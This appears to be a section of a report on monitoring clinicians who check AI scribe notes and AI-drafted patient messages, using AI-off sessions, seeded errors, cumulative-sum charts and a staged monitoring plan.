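In an AI-off session, clinicians work without the system for a randomly chosen half-day. These sessions measure whether clinicians can still do the task unaided, which the colonoscopy studies tested with conflicting results. The sessions do not measure how well clinicians check the AI's output, because there is none to check.

For AI scribes, a colleague could compare the notes clinicians write unaided with recordings and count the omissions. Trainees are probably the most important group to test. Preston and colleagues point out that clinicians organise their thinking partly by writing notes, and that trainees learn to reason by doing it.

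The sessions should not take much extra time. The Swedish clinicians estimated that the scribe saved them a median of two minutes per note, so a half-day with eight patients would take about 16 minutes longer without it. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 164 emergency clinicians who used AI for only some notes spent about as long editing with it (median 19.2 minutes) as without it (18.4 minutes).

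Randomly selecting which consultations are documented without the scribe avoids a bias in the unaided notes that some clinicians already write. These clinicians choose when to use the scribe, and they may leave it off for unusually simple or sensitive consultations.

For patient messages, the software could use the physician-first order from the GPT-4 trial by occasionally hiding the AI draft until the clinician has written the main points of her own reply. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, a draft saves about 20 seconds per message, so doing this for one message in 20 would add little time.

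### Cumulative-sum charts, step by step

Comparing one quarter with the next can leave a problem unnoticed for months. A cumulative-sum chart, which the Japanese researchers used to follow endoscopists, updates after every case. To detect a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%, a hospital could use these rules:

1. Start the total at 0.
2. Subtract 1 each time a clinician catches a seeded error, but never let the total go below 0.
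3. Add 6 each time a clinician misses one.
4. Investigate if the total reaches 30, then restart at 0.

| Seeded case | Result | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | None, already at 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | +6 | 6 |
| 3 | Caught | −1 | 5 |
| 4 | Caught | −1 | 4 |
| 5 | Missed | +6 | 10 |
| 6 | Caught | −1 | 9 |

At a 90% catch rate, ten cases include on average nine catches and one miss. Their points add up to −3, so the total keeps returning to 0. At 80%, ten cases include on average eight catches and two misses. Their points add up to +4, so the total climbs.

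The 6 comes from comparing how likely each result is at the two catch rates. A miss is twice as likely at 80% as at 90%, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69. A catch is slightly less likely at 80%, and the natural logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.9 is −0.12. A miss therefore favors the 80% rate about six times as strongly as a catch favors the 90% rate.

With a threshold of 30, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 920 seeded cases on average if the catch rate stays at 90%. If the rate falls to 80%, the chart reaches the threshold after about 60 cases on average. At 200 cases a quarter, that means a false alarm about every 14 months, and about four weeks to detect the fall to 80%. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a fall.

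The chart only organises data collected by another method, so it can't correct for unrealistic seeded cases. It also assumes the hospital knows the original catch rate. If that rate was really 85%, the total would tend to climb slowly even though nobody's vigilance had changed.

### Safety, surveillance and gaming

Seeded errors could harm patients, unlike the fictional bombs used to test airport screeners. A wrong dose planted in a real patient's note could reach a pharmacy if the software failed to remove it. The hospital should keep the planted text outside the medical record and restore the original draft before the clinician can finalise the note. It should not seed urgent cases, and should suspend the programme if a planted error reaches a record. A hospital that cannot guarantee these safeguards should use only fictional messages and old scans.

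Staff may reasonably see the programme as surveillance, especially if managers copy the airports' practice of retraining individuals who score badly. There is a strong statistical argument against copying it. With ten seeded cases a quarter, a clinician who catches 90% of errors has a 7% chance of missing three or more. If all 20 clinicians were that good, a rule that flagged anyone with three or more misses would still flag one or two of them in a typical quarter. About two-thirds of the time, the rule would also fail to flag a clinician whose catch rate had fallen to 80%. A separate cumulative-sum chart for each clinician would not solve this, since reaching 60 cases would take a year and a half.

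It is therefore better to judge the group's results and show each clinician her own in private. Staff should know that seeded cases exist, but not when they will appear. The hospital should also agree with them in writing that it will not use the results to discipline them.

People can also game the measures. If managers watch the share of unedited notes, a clinician can change a comma in each one. The Swedish scribe requires a review period before clinicians can transfer a note to the medical record, but a clinician could let the time pass without reading the note. Someone who rejects every unusual statement will catch most seeded errors. The hospital should also seed drafts that look odd but are correct, such as one with an unusually high dose that the patient really takes, and count how often clinicians wrongly change them.

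### A monitoring plan

Little long-term clinical evidence exists to guide a monitoring plan. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covered 140 studies, but only 11 concerned administrative work and documentation, and only four of those compared the output with a correct answer. Jackson and colleagues found that studies seldom follow decisions over time. Sanmark and colleagues covered 18 months but measured edits rather than errors. Nobody can therefore tell a hospital whether its clinicians' catch rate will fall, or how fast.

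The plan below is for the group of 20 clinicians who use an AI scribe and AI-drafted messages. Its numbers are starting points, and nobody has tested the plan as a whole.

| When | What the group does | What should prompt a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| First three months | Collects a baseline from 200 seeded cases, 100 re-read notes, editing data and one AI-off session per clinician | A catch rate already below the one the hospital assumed |
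| Every week | Compares the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes with the baseline, by type of visit and device | A change of ten percentage points that lasts a month |
| Continuously | Seeds about 15 cases a week and updates the cumulative-sum chart | A total of 30 |
| Every quarter | Re-reads 100 random notes | Any serious error that a clinician missed, or a catch rate well below the seeded one |
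| Every six months | Runs one AI-off session per clinician | More omissions than in the first session |
| After a scribe update | Re-reads another 100 notes | A new type of error, or a clear change in the error rate |

At the Davis rate, 100 re-read notes would contain about 40 errors of any severity, enough for a rough check on the seeded results. Re-reading them would take about 25 hours a quarter.

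The group should compare each quarter's catch rate with its first baseline. If it compared each quarter only with the one before, the rate could slip from 90% to 88% to 86% without causing concern. The group also needs a minimum catch rate, based on how many serious errors it is willing to let through. Clinicians may be unusually careful in the first months, so a small fall from the baseline can be acceptable if the rate stays above the minimum.

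When a threshold is crossed, the group should first check that the seeded cases have not become harder and that the scribe has not changed. The pattern of misses can then suggest a response:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians miss more errors late in a long session | Vigilance decrement or tiredness | Shorter sessions, breaks, and checking each note soon after the visit |
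| They miss errors at all hours, but find them when told that a draft contains one | Complacency | Redesign of the checking task |
| They miss errors even when told to look, or their unaided notes get worse | Deskilling, or never having learned the skill | Retraining with feedback, and regular work without the AI |
| They miss mostly one type of error, such as omissions | A draft that hides this type of error | Redesign of the draft |
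| The catch rate stays below the minimum after these changes | Checking that cannot make this use of the AI safe enough | A lower autonomy level |

Rest is the easiest response to try when vigilance drops, but the right amount is uncertain. The EU lets airport officers inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. A hospital could compare misses at the start and end of sessions before limiting their length.

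Hospitals should not automatically respond to complacency with retraining. Preston and colleagues argue that hospitals should redesign the work, because neither training nor accountability seems to be a workable way to prevent over-reliance. For example, the scribe could list topics from the conversation that it left out of the note, and let the clinician click on a sentence to see the words it came from. It could also highlight new drugs, doses and diagnoses so that the clinician checks those first. The hospital would have to test these features with seeded cases too, because clinicians might stop checking anything that isn't highlighted.

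An AI scribe already has a low autonomy level, so lowering it further means having it write less of the note. The scribe could draft the patient's history while the clinician writes the diagnosis and treatment plan. For patient messages, the AI could keep drafting replies about appointments but stop drafting those about symptoms or doses. Once the cause is fixed, the hospital could restore full drafts for a few clinicians, then extend them to the rest if the catch rate has recovered on 200 new seeded cases.
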